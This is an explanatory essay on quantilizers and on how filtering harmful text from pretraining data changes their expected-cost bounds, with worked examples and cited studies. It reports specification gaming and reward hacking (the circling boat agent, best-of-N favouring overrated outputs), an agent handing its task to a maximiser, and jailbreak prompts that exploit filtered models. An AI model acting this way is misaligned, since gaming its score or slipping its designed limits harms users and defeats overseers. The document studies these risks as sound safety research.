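# Harm filtering of pretraining data and its effect on quantilizer cost bounds

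## Quantilizers, base distributions and harm filters

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the one it rates highest. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea in 2015. A quantilizer's expected harm is guaranteed to be at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from some trusted source of ordinary behaviour, such as a person doing the same job. Harm filtering means deleting toxic or dangerous documents from a language model's training text before training the model. When a language model serves as the quantilizer's trusted source, its training text affects how much harm the guarantee allows.

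### The trouble with maximising

In the standard picture, an agent has a utility function, a rule that scores every possible action, and it takes the action with the highest score. But nobody manages to write down everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash. Milder versions of this have already happened, and *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in a small circle, hitting the same boost for points, and never finished the race. In another, simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

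A score can track what people want quite well across ordinary actions and still fail for the actions that score highest. This is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a language model's high scores go with real quality early in training, but hard optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the score.

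*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a toy example in which a model chooses among three answers to a question. The score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that the scorer likes.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Y | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Z | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A maximiser always gives answer Z, the worst of the three, which the model on its own would produce once in fifty tries. Checking the score against the two common answers would not reveal the problem with the score, because X beats Y on both columns.

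### Taylor's proposal

Taylor's remedy starts from a base distribution over actions, written γ, that people already have some reason to trust. It might be the distribution of actions humans would take if given the task. Ordinary actions have a high probability under γ and bizarre ones a very low probability.

A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution γ by utility and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then samples from these actions in proportion to their probabilities under γ. With q = 0.1, it takes a random action from the top 10 per cent. With q = 1, it imitates γ. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that have some probability under γ.

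Now let c(a) be the harm of an action a that the utility function misses. Call this the cost, and suppose that it is never negative. The average of c under γ is the base cost, C, which is the hidden harm to expect from letting the trusted source act on its own. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, the guarantee needs two lines:

1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. The quantilizer stretches a slice of probability of size q until it has size 1, so each action it keeps becomes 1/q times likelier. An action that straddles the cut-off gains less than that, and everything below the cut-off drops to zero.
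2. The expected cost is therefore Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = C/q.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one human trading plan in a million would set off a crash and do $10 billion of damage, and that the others do no hidden harm. Then C is $10,000 per plan. A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10 times C, or $100,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times C, or $1 million. The MIRI announcement gives these same factors. If the crash plan is also the most profitable, a maximiser picks it with certainty and the expected cost is $10 billion.

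The bound's main attraction is that its proof uses no knowledge of which actions are costly. It needs only C and the condition that an action's hidden effects may do harm but never good. The bound is therefore useful to designers who can't list the dangerous actions and forbid them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, compares the situation to picking an apple at random from a big heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if you don't know which apple is bad. As *Embedded Agency* also explains, the worst case is when all of the error is in the top fraction, and the expected error is then C/q.

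Quantilizing is also optimal in one sense, and Carey restates Taylor's argument for this in a February 2019 forum post, *When to use quantilization*. The density ratio is how many times more likely the agent makes an action than γ does. If that ratio is very high for some action, a cost function that puts all of the harm on that action gives the agent a far higher expected cost than sampling from γ would. A guarantee against every possible cost function therefore requires a cap on the ratio, and quantilizing gets the most utility for any given cap.

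In the three-answer example, sampling straight from the model gives an average true quality of about 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 mostly answers X and averages 0.88. At q = 0.1 it answers Z one time in five, and the average falls to 0.80. At q = 0.02 or below it always answers Z, and the average is 0.40. But its average score on the faulty measure rises at every step. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until things fail, possibly all at once.

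The MIRI announcement also describes other weaknesses. Quantilizers behave badly over repeated decisions, because the factors by which each decision can raise an action's probability multiply. An agent that quantilizes two decisions separately at q = 1/8 can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as it is under γ, while quantilizing the pair as one decision would cap the factor at 8. Quantilizers also behave badly when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or extremely bad consequences.

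Few experiments have tested quantilizers, and the results are mixed. Carey tried them on three simulated control tasks and games, with recorded human play as the base distribution and a deliberately faulty score. In all three, the agent that simply maximised the score gamed it and did poorly on the true objective, while the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in a hopping-robot task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a car-driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only one of the three where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey suggests that a likely reason for such gaps is that the agents saw only samples from the base distribution, so they could only approximate the quantilizer that the theorem describes.

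### Where a trusted distribution might come from

Everything in the bound apart from q depends on γ. If the trusted source does a lot of hidden harm, C is large, and C/q is larger still. Nobody can write down the probability of every action a sensible person might take, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the error in one.

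Language models seemed to offer a suitable base distribution, because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing roughly samples what a person might write next, including a person's plan for carrying out a task. Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes training a large model on human text, then prompting it with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish the task and is about to describe how. The base distribution γ is the model's distribution over continuations of that prompt. The quantilizer draws about 1/q continuations from γ and returns the one that scores best.

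Drawing N answers and keeping the best (best-of-N) isn't exactly quantilizing, but it has nearly the same guarantee. An answer can only win if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under γ. Line 2 of the proof therefore holds with N in place of 1/q, and ten draws have the same bound as a 0.1-quantilizer. Best-of-N also shares the quantilizer's weakness. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, points out that as N grows, the top score increasingly belongs to a candidate that the scorer has overrated. In its tests, spreading the choice over several high scorers helped modestly, but spreading it very evenly lost most of the benefit of selection.

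Jermyn doubts the whole approach. The prompt may lead the model to write as someone who only believes he is good. Asking for a more capable writer makes the output both more useful and more dangerous. Drawing more samples does the same, since the rarer outputs may include one in the voice of something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI. The method also takes a lot of compute, because picking the best of 100 samples means running the model 100 times for under seven bits of selection. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing doesn't make such models much more useful for safety.

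*RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), a brief forum note, had already argued, more pessimistically, that a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, can be treated as a quantilizer, but that its q is then the likelihood that a human would have written the prompt. If a prompt would appear once in a billion human texts, the bound allows a billion times the base cost, which is too loose to be reassuring.

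A reply to Jermyn's post is more relevant to harm filtering than the post itself. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off between safety and selection to be fairly unimportant, and thought the bigger vulnerabilities come from "the training distribution actually not being safe in the first place". The reply is two sentences long and offers no evidence, but the formula gives it some support. The designer chooses q and so knows its exact value, but nobody knows C. A designer who moves from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 can see that the bound becomes ten times looser, while one who underestimates C by a factor of a thousand gets a bound that is too low by the same factor, with no sign of the error.

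The idea of staying close to a trusted base spread beyond forums. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe the leading language models of the time as agents trained to earn reward while a penalty keeps them near a purely predictive "base policy", and they name quantilization as a closely related approach. They write that a "trusted" base need not be trustworthy in every respect, as long as it avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue. They stress that a trained model only approximates the people it imitates, so the bound also depends on calibration, meaning whether the model's probabilities match how often things happen.

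### From training text to γ

How a developer might lower C for a language model depends on how the model gets its probabilities. It gets them mainly from pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next. After hundreds of billions of tokens or more, the model's probabilities reflect the text it saw. In shorter later stages, together called post-training, the developer teaches the model to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, note that pretraining accounts for the vast majority of the data a model sees and gives it most of its knowledge and capabilities.

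This suggests that removing harmful text from the pretraining data should lower C. A model that imitates text containing insults, scams and weapon recipes will give them some probability. Removing them should reduce that probability, and with it the probability of harmful actions under γ.

Developers discard most of the text they collect for reasons unrelated to harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) measured how much of a body of text survives some common filters. A filter for English left 28.2 per cent of it, and a filter against repetitive documents left 45.3 per cent. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known dataset, keeps 2.1 per cent of its original pool after deduplication and quality filtering. The "human text" behind a language model is therefore already heavily selected before developers apply any harm filter.

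### How a harm filter works

A harm filter works much like the English filter. A program scores each document for how harmful it looks, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Minder and colleagues, for instance, used a classifier to rate roughly 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They counted level 3 and above as harmful, which came to 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5 per cent of the total. A developer can also filter documents without deleting them. For their filtered comparison model, Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents in the input but switched off the training signal on them, so the model never learned to predict them.

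Scoring every document with a good classifier takes computing time, so some pipelines start with a cruder filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model compile a list of indicative terms from about 24,000 relevant papers and other documents, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. This cleared 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents with almost no computation. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

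Any filter of this sort will remove some harmless documents (false positives), such as a virology lecture or a news report about a poisoning, and keep some harmful ones (false negatives). Lowering the threshold for removal reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Because harmful text is rare, even a fairly accurate filter can remove many more harmless documents than harmful ones. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a million are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It removes 9,500 harmful documents and misses 500, but it also removes 49,500 harmless ones, which make up about five-sixths of everything it removes.

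Real pipelines show the same pressure. In the last phase of training, the keyword list used by O'Brien and colleagues removed 9.36 per cent of documents when applied alone. Adding the classifier as a second check cleared nearly half of these, reducing the figure to 4.96 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues still deliberately leaned towards removing too much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did the same when filtering text about AI systems. Its keyword filter flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data, and the paper concedes that such a blunt rule probably wouldn't suit a commercial training run.

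A filter can also work on single tokens, which spares the harmless parts of a mixed document, but the threshold problem remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) varied the cut-off of one classifier and found that aggressive settings can remove nearly all of the unwanted material, but also most of the wanted material. Large enough models still achieved a good trade-off between the two, but heavier filtering made them worse on the text they were supposed to handle normally.

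The filter's false negatives leave harmful behaviour in γ, which keeps C higher. Its false positives remove ordinary text, and with it some of the useful actions that a quantilizer would rank near the top. Even correct removals may have a drawback, because a model trained without examples of threats or fraud could be worse at recognising when it is producing them.

If a designer will accept an expected cost of r, the smallest safe setting is q = C/r. A harm filter that cut C to a tenth would therefore let the designer move from the top 10 per cent of actions to the top 1 per cent with the same bound, or keep q the same and have a bound ten times tighter. But the people who build filters measure how often a model produces toxic text, or how many questions about dangerous biology it answers correctly, rather than C. Deriving the bound from those figures takes an argument as well as an experiment.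 The open question is whether filtering lowers C enough to justify what it removes.

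## When removing harmful actions tightens the cost bound

The easiest harm filter to reason about acts directly on the base distribution γ. It deletes a set of actions, F, and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining actions the same. No filter on training text does exactly this, because training a model on less text can shift its probabilities in many ways. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a short reference page, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. An ideal filter is also useful as a theoretical tool, because it shows which quantities determine whether filtering helps. The results about filtering below apply the 1/q lemma (a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as its base distribution does) to a filtered distribution. They are not theorems from Taylor's or Carey's papers.

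Suppose one action in 10,000 under γ is harmful, each harmful action has a cost of 1,000, and all other actions have a cost of zero. The base cost C is then 0.1, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a cost bound of C/q = 0.1/0.01 = 10.

### What deletion does to the base cost

Write m for the removed share, which is the probability that F had under γ, and E[c|F] for the average cost of an action in F. Deleting F takes m·E[c|F] out of the base cost. It also leaves only 1 − m of the probability, so every kept action has to become 1/(1 − m) times likelier to bring the total back to 1. The base cost of the filtered distribution, γ′, is therefore

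C′ = (C − m·E[c|F]) / (1 − m)

and a quantilizer that uses γ′ has an expected cost of at most C′/q. A line of algebra shows that C′ is below C exactly when E[c|F] is above C. In words, the bound tightens if the deleted actions cost more than the average action, and loosens if they cost less.

Suppose a filter deletes 90 per cent of the harmful actions and, by mistake, 8 per cent of the harmless ones. It removes 0.00009 of harmful probability and about 0.08 of harmless probability, so roughly 99.9 per cent of the probability it deletes is harmless. The filter still tightens the bound, because the deleted actions have an average cost of 1.12, about eleven times the base cost, and the condition requires only that this average exceed the base cost. C′ is 0.01/0.92, or about 0.0109, and the bound falls from 10 to about 1.09.

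If every harmful action costs the same, the condition is met when the filter deletes harmful actions at a higher rate than harmless ones. A filter that deletes 9 per cent of harmful actions and 8 per cent of harmless ones would narrowly pass. This test doesn't depend on how rare harmful actions are, so the base-rate problem can't raise C by itself, even though it makes real filters delete many harmless documents.

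How far C falls depends mostly on how much of the cost the filter misses. Deleting harmless actions only raises C′, so the filter must remove more than 90 per cent of the cost to cut C tenfold. If it also removes 8 per cent of the harmless actions, it must remove 90.8 per cent of the cost for a tenfold cut and 99.1 per cent for a hundredfold cut.

Those percentages refer to cost, and a filter can remove a much larger share of harmful actions than of their cost. Suppose half of the total cost in the example came from the worst thousandth of the harmful actions, and the filter caught 90 per cent of harmful actions but none of that worst thousandth. It would remove only about 45 per cent of the cost, and the bound would fall to about 6 instead of 1.09.

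### When nobody knows where the cost lies

If the designer estimated C before filtering and doesn't know whether F contained any of that cost, they can't subtract anything from C. The filter multiplies the probability of each kept action by 1/(1 − m), and the quantilizer can multiply it again by up to 1/q, so the density ratio to the original γ can reach 1/(q(1 − m)). The cost bound is then C/(q(1 − m)), which is looser than the bound of C/q before filtering.

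In the example, the bound rises from 10 to about 10.9. The new bound equals C′/q exactly if all the cost lies outside F, because the filter then deleted 8 per cent of the actions without removing any harm. The designer could restore the old guarantee by raising q from 0.01 to 0.0109.

A loss of 9 per cent is tolerable, but heavier filtering loosens the bound further. Deleting half of γ doubles it. If documents corresponded one to one with actions, filtering as heavily as DCLM-Baseline does would multiply the bound by about 48. A cost estimate for the raw pool would then be nearly useless as a guarantee for the filtered dataset.

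Cost can easily lie outside F, because the harms that worry designers of powerful agents often don't look like harmful text. One such action is to hand the task to a maximiser, which would defeat the purpose of quantilizing. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this as long as the action is very unlikely under γ. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing procedure when it improves itself or builds new agents. A toxicity filter wouldn't reduce this risk. It would keep a short script that tries every trading strategy and runs the most profitable one, because the script contains no toxic language. If the filter deletes 8 per cent of everything else, the script becomes 8.7 per cent more likely.

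The designer can avoid the problem by measuring the cost of the filtered distribution γ′ directly. This takes more samples than measuring the cost of γ, especially if the filter is good. In the example, 100,000 draws from the original γ would contain about ten harmful actions, enough for a rough estimate. After filtering, it would take nearly a million draws to see ten.

### When the task has a minimum standard

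Keeping q fixed at 0.01 means always sampling from the top 1 per cent of the actions that remain after filtering. If the filter has removed many of the best actions, the top 1 per cent now includes worse ones, which are not good enough for some tasks. For example, a designer who needs a program that passes its tests will keep drawing from the model until one passes. This designer in effect holds the utility threshold fixed and lets q change.

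Let T be the set of actions above the old threshold, which had probability q under γ. Say the filter deletes a share t of T's probability and a share s of the total cost. What remains of T has an original probability of (1 − t)q, and at worst it holds all of the remaining cost, (1 − s)C. The bound at the old threshold is therefore

(1 − s)C / ((1 − t)q)

This is an improvement only if s is larger than t. The filter has to remove a larger share of the total cost than of the top-ranked actions. (At a fixed q, the same comparison is between s and m.)

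Every filter in the table removes 90 per cent of the cost and 8 per cent of all actions. The filters differ only in how many of the top-ranked actions they remove.

| Share of the old top 1% deleted | Average draws until one passes | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 10 |
| 8% | 100 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 184 | 2 |
| 90% | 920 | 10 |
| 95% | 1,840 | 20 |

In each row, the bound is the base cost multiplied by the average number of draws. A designer can therefore use a rise in the number of draws as a warning sign without knowing which actions are harmful. If a filtered model needs eighteen times as many draws to produce something acceptable, the bound doubles even if filtering cuts the base cost ninefold.

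The designer could also keep q at 0.01 and accept lower-ranked actions. If half of the old top 1 per cent were removed, the quantilizer would sample from about the top 1.45 per cent of the old ranking. Removing 95 per cent of it would extend that range to nearly the top 2 per cent. The bound would stay at 1.09, but the agent would be less useful.

How many top-ranked actions a filter removes depends on the task. Deleting text about dangerous viruses should hardly affect an agent that plans delivery routes, but it could remove most of the best answers to a question about vaccine design. A filter can therefore tighten the bound for one task and loosen it for another, with the same γ and q.

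*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a quantilizer by a fixed reward threshold, δ. The agent moves between states, some of which are "corrupt", meaning that the reward it observes there is wrong. It explores, lists every state whose observed reward is at least δ on a scale from 0 to 1, picks one at random and stays there. If n of the N listed states are corrupt, its average shortfall from the best possible reward is at most 1 − δ(1 − n/N). At a given threshold, this bound depends only on the corrupt share of the list, n/N. If at most 0.1 per cent of all states are corrupt and high-reward states are common enough, a well-chosen threshold keeps the average shortfall to about 0.06.

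A filter can raise the corrupt share of the list without adding any corrupt states. With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the list has about 32 entries. If the filter deletes half of those entries but misses the corrupt state, the limit on the shortfall rises from 0.06 to 0.09.

Their experiments varied the number of good options. The agent moved around a small grid with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four good squares worth 0.9 each. At a threshold of 0.8, the quantilizing agent's average true reward was 0.05 with one good square, 0.50 with two and 0.77 with four. Its observed reward fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.92, so it did not reflect the improvement. A standard reward-maximising learner never averaged more than about 0.03 in true reward. Individual runs varied a lot, and the result with one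 good square is well below the 0.45 that an even draw between the two squares should give. Still, the pattern supports the threshold result. Going from four good squares to one is equivalent to applying a filter that removes good options and leaves the bad one.

The same paper gives a more hopeful example, the boat race in which the agent went round in circles. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy, so Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilizer could accept a score lower by about that much and choose from a large range of ways to win. When so many good options score just below the top, a filter would have to delete a great many of them to do any damage.

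### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

The bound C/q assumes that cost is never negative. Carey relaxes this assumption in what the paper calls a robust reward problem. The agent's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden reward, which the designer left out. The agent also gets human demonstrations, which serve as γ. The only assumption connecting the hidden reward to the demonstrations is that it averages at least −L over them. The designer may therefore forget to specify a danger, but the demonstrators must mostly avoid it. If the hidden reward is never positive, L is an upper bound on the base cost C.

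Now let hidden reward be positive for some actions, up to a ceiling b. Carey proves that the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most

(L + (1 − q)b) / q

The bound needs the extra term because L is a net figure. The actions outside the top fraction may each do up to b of unnoticed good, which could offset an equal total amount of harm inside the top fraction. A quantilizer samples only from the top fraction, so it keeps that harm without the good that offset it. In the running example, if the 0.1 is a net figure and the ceiling b is 1, the bound at q = 0.01 is 109, compared with 10 without the extra term. A filter that cut the net loss tenfold, to 0.01, would lower the bound only to 100.

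A designer can avoid the extra term by counting only harms and ignoring hidden benefits. C is defined this way, so C/q still holds even if the actions also do good. But an evaluation that measures only whether a model's outputs are good or bad on balance can't be used to calculate C. And where ordinary actions tend to have both large harms and large benefits, C is large.

Carey proves that if hidden reward is unlimited in both directions and the designer knows only its average over the demonstrations, any strategy other than copying the demonstrations exactly can have an unlimited expected loss. The proof uses one action that the agent takes more often than the demonstrators do and one that it takes less often. The first is given a hidden harm and the second a hidden benefit, sized so that the two cancel out over the demonstrations. The average there is zero, so the condition holds, but the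 agent's expected loss grows without limit as the harm and benefit are scaled up together.

The proof applies to a filter even without quantilization. An agent that imitates γ′ takes the kept actions more often than γ does and never takes the deleted ones. If hidden benefits in F offset hidden harms in the kept actions, deleting F removes that offset. The imitator has a guarantee only if the designer has new evidence about the average hidden reward under γ′.

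Carey also considers the reverse situation, in which hidden harm has a limit and hidden benefit has none. The best guarantee then comes from either pure maximising or pure imitation, rather than from quantilizing in between. Filtering can improve the imitator's guarantee by lowering L. It improves the maximiser's guarantee only if it also lowers the worst harm that any remaining action could do, and it may delete the highest-scoring action.

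It takes judgement to decide which of these situations a real task falls into. Carey's pinball game had a ceiling because its hidden reward was only a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Toxic or hazardous output looks similar, since an insult or a weapon recipe rarely does much unnoticed good. It is harder to be confident about an agent that runs a business or a laboratory.

Carey also shows that a strategy's possible loss has no limit if it gives any probability to an action that never occurs in the demonstrations. A bound calculated from γ′ therefore holds only while the agent gives every deleted action in F zero probability. If anything brings one of those actions back, the bound no longer applies, however small C′ is.

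### Several decisions in a row

Most useful tasks take more than one decision. Let C now be the average cost of a complete plan with k steps. If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the factors of 1/q multiply, so a plan can become (1/q)^k times as likely as under γ. The cost bound then becomes C/q^k.

With q = 0.1 and C = 0.1, a single decision over whole plans has a cost bound of 1. The filter from the running example lowers this to about 0.11. If the agent then splits the plan into two steps and quantilizes each, the bound rises to 1.09, slightly above the bound for a single decision without the filter. With three steps it is 10.9. Gentler selection has the same problem over enough steps. An agent that kept only the better half of the options for each of 20 successive words could make a particular sentence about a million times likelier than it is under γ.

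Stepwise selection is tempting because it needs few samples. Drawing ten options at each of three steps means sampling 30 steps in total. Equally strong selection over whole plans would require drawing about 1,000 plans, or 3,000 steps. The cost bound is 1,000 times C in both cases, but a designer who sees only 30 draws may not realise how hard the agent is optimising.

The factor is smaller when the steps are independent and the harm of a plan is the sum of the harms of its steps. Each step's expected cost is then at most 1/q times its expected cost under γ, so the same bound holds for the total. The larger factor matters when harm comes from a combination of steps. For example, an agent ordering chemicals for a laboratory might place orders that are each routine but together supply the ingredients for a poison. Under γ, that set of orders would occur only by a rare coincidence. An agent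 that quantilizes each order separately could make that set far more likely without any single order looking unusual.

A filter that judges actions one at a time can't delete the dangerous combination without deleting at least one of its routine parts, and it keeps those parts because each looks harmless on its own. The cost then lies outside F, and filtering loosens the bound slightly at every step. A filter that read whole plans could catch the combination, just as quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 1/q.

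Everitt and colleagues describe a problem particular to choosing among whole policies (complete rules for how to act). If a single corrupt state has a very high observed reward and many routes leading into it, most of the top-scoring policies may be different ways of reaching that state, so picking one at random achieves little. They propose an agent that samples among policies whose rewards come from separate states, but they call it unsuitable for practical use because of the data and computation it needs. Deleting nine-tenths of the routes would not solve the problem if the remaining tenth could still fill the top fraction.

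### A tighter bound and a lower cost

How close a quantilizer's actual expected cost comes to C/q depends on where the harmful actions rank. In the unfiltered example, if harmful actions are spread evenly through the ranking, the 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost is 0.1, the same as the base cost and a hundredth of the bound. If they are all in the top 1 per cent, the expected cost is 10, which equals the bound.

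Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns against ranking methods by upper bounds of this kind and gives a small counterexample. Three possible outputs start out equally likely, and a faulty scorer overrates one of them. The first method can move far from the starting distribution, but only by shifting probability away from the overrated output. The second can barely move, but it shifts probability towards that output. By a standard measure of distance, the first method moves about twenty times as far, so an error bound based on distance would be larger for it. Yet its largest error is 0.33, compared with 0.40 for the second.

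The same thing can happen with a filter. Suppose 90 per cent of the harmful actions in the running example are crude and rank low, while the other 10 per cent are subtle and rank at the very top. Before filtering, the quantilizer's actual expected cost is 1, because only the subtle harmful actions are in its top 1 per cent. The filter removes all the crude actions, none of the subtle ones, and 8 per cent of the harmless actions throughout the ranking. The bound falls from 10 to 1.09, but the actual cost rises from 1 to 1.09, because the subtle harmful actions all remain and now make up a larger share of the top 1 per cent. If the designer keeps the old threshold and the filter has deleted half of the top 1 per cent, the actual cost doubles to 2 while the bound falls from 10 to 2.

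This arrangement is plausible. A classifier can easily detect a plan full of threats, which is probably a poor plan anyway, while a well-written fraudulent plan may evade detection and score highly.

The bound can also loosen while the actual cost falls. Suppose all the harmful actions rank just inside the old cut-off, and the filter deletes 8 per cent of γ, all of it harmless and low-ranked. The bound loosens from 10 to 10.9. But the new top 1 per cent covers only the top 0.92 per cent of the old ranking, which excludes the harmful actions, so the actual cost falls from 10 to zero.

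Removing harmless options can raise a quantilizer's expected cost, because that cost is an average over the options it keeps. The worst case behaves differently, since the worst remaining option can't be worse than the worst one before. Wahi proves a general result of this kind: if one set of policies contains another, the scorer's worst-case overestimate is no larger on the smaller set.

Where the scorer's mistakes lie matters as much as how many there are. Wahi also works through an example with five outputs and two scorers, using the same base distribution and selection method for both. One scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs. Under that scorer, best-of-N selection first raises true quality from 0.31 to 0.68 as N grows, then lowers it towards 0.10. The other scorer overrates a worthless output that has half of the probability in the base distribution, and selection lowers true quality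 from the start.

A designer who can't tell where the harmful actions rank still has good reason to prefer a bound of 1.09 to one of 10, because the tighter bound rules out an expected cost of 10, which the designer couldn't do before filtering. Finding out whether the actual cost has fallen requires measuring outputs the quantilizer has chosen. In the example with subtle harmful actions, about one output in 1,000 was harmful before filtering and about one in 920 afterwards. Best-of-N needs about 100 draws from the model for each output, so seeing even ten harmful outputs would take nearly a million draws.

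## What changes when the base distribution is a trained model

To filter a language model's pretraining text, the developer deletes documents and trains a new model on the rest. That training determines the new model's distribution over actions, so filtering the text cannot apply the ideal filter to the original model.

### Deleting documents instead of actions

A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, because its last step uses a formula (the softmax) that turns the score for each possible next token into a positive probability. Carey's warning about actions that never occur in the demonstrations therefore applies to a filtered model too. Filtering can make the deleted actions rarer but not impossible, so if their cost has no upper bound, neither does the expected cost.

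How much rarer filtering makes harmful outputs depends on what the model can learn from the fragments that remain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. The paper's experiments used medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Deleting whole medical documents left a model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Hiding individual medical tokens, wherever they occurred, raised that factor from 30 to over 7,000. The document classifier scored 0.94 out of 1 at classifying whole documents in test data, so much of the difference probably came from medical passages inside documents that it correctly kept.

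Further training can also quickly restore what a filter removes. In *DETER* (2026), another study of medical filtering, the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of extra training on medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

A model can produce some harmful actions without having trained on harmful documents. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines a model that writes as a biologist whose very useful invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. A model could come up with that invention from ordinary biology papers that a sensible filter would keep.

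The share of documents that a filter deletes is therefore a poor guide to the removed share m. The keyword list used by O'Brien and colleagues flagged about 8 per cent of pretraining documents, but this doesn't make m equal to 0.08, because m varies from one prompt to another. The formula for C′ is still correct, but using it requires m and the cost of the deleted actions, neither of which can be calculated from a document count.

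### One average and many prompts

The base cost C is an average over everything the base distribution might do, but a quantilizer built from a language model ranks only the continuations of one prompt. Its cost bound is therefore C(x)/q, where C(x) is the base cost given prompt x. These bounds average to C/q if prompts are drawn at random from the same mix the designer used to estimate C, but this is not guaranteed if a user picks the prompt. For any particular prompt, C implies only that C(x) is at most C divided by the prompt's probability, and this limit is too high to be useful when the prompt is rare.

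If q = 0.01 and harmful continuations make up at least 1 per cent of γ for some prompt, they could fill the whole top 1 per cent, and the guarantee then does not rule out a harmful answer every time. Filtering that cuts the harmful share for that prompt from 20 per cent to 2 per cent would make a harmful answer ten times less likely from a model that answers with a single draw. It would not improve the quantilizer's guarantee for that prompt, because 2 per cent is still enough to fill the top 1 per cent.

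The average rate of harmful answers can also fall while the rate on dangerous prompts rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. An unfiltered model gives harmful answers to 20 per cent of attacks and 0.008 per cent of ordinary prompts, so about one answer in 10,000 is harmful overall. Filtering cuts the rate on ordinary prompts tenfold but doubles the rate on attacks to 40 per cent. The overall rate falls by about half, so the filter would look like a success in an evaluation that reported only the average.

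O'Brien and colleagues found a rise of this kind under attack. They tested two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters from another research group, one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. In one attack, the prompt included examples of compliance with harmful requests. Across the versions tested, the filtered models were on average substantially more vulnerable to this attack than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. A model may need some harmful text in training to learn to resist such prompts, and a prompt can also supply information that the filter removed.

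### Calibrated to which frequencies?

A guarantee that relies on a model's probabilities holds only if they are right in some sense. The usual test is calibration. When a calibrated model gives events a probability of 10 per cent, about one in ten of them happens.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why ordinary pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Training lowers a loss, which is a penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually came next. If a model could reduce this loss just by scaling down all its high probabilities by the same factor, training should find that simple adjustment, so little systematic overconfidence should remain. Consistent with this argument, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining. Later reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, so it can undo the calibration. A designer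 who wants calibrated probabilities therefore has some reason to quantilize the pretrained model instead of the finished chatbot.

Training calculates the loss on the training text, so a model trained on filtered text learns to match the frequencies in that text. Suppose people answer an insult with another insult 30 per cent of the time, and a filter deletes so many of these exchanges that the figure in the remaining text is 3 per cent. A model that predicts 3 per cent is perfectly calibrated to its corpus, but its prediction is ten times lower than the rate at which people return insults.

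For insults, the developer wanted that gap. But it also weakens the original reason for trusting γ. If people have done a job for years, a designer has some record of how often they cause disasters and can apply it to a model that imitates them. A filtered model imitates only a selection of what they wrote. Filtering may remove a forged invoice, but also the email from the accountant who noticed the forgery and reported it. The filtered model could be safer or more dangerous than the people, and the designer can no longer tell which from their record.

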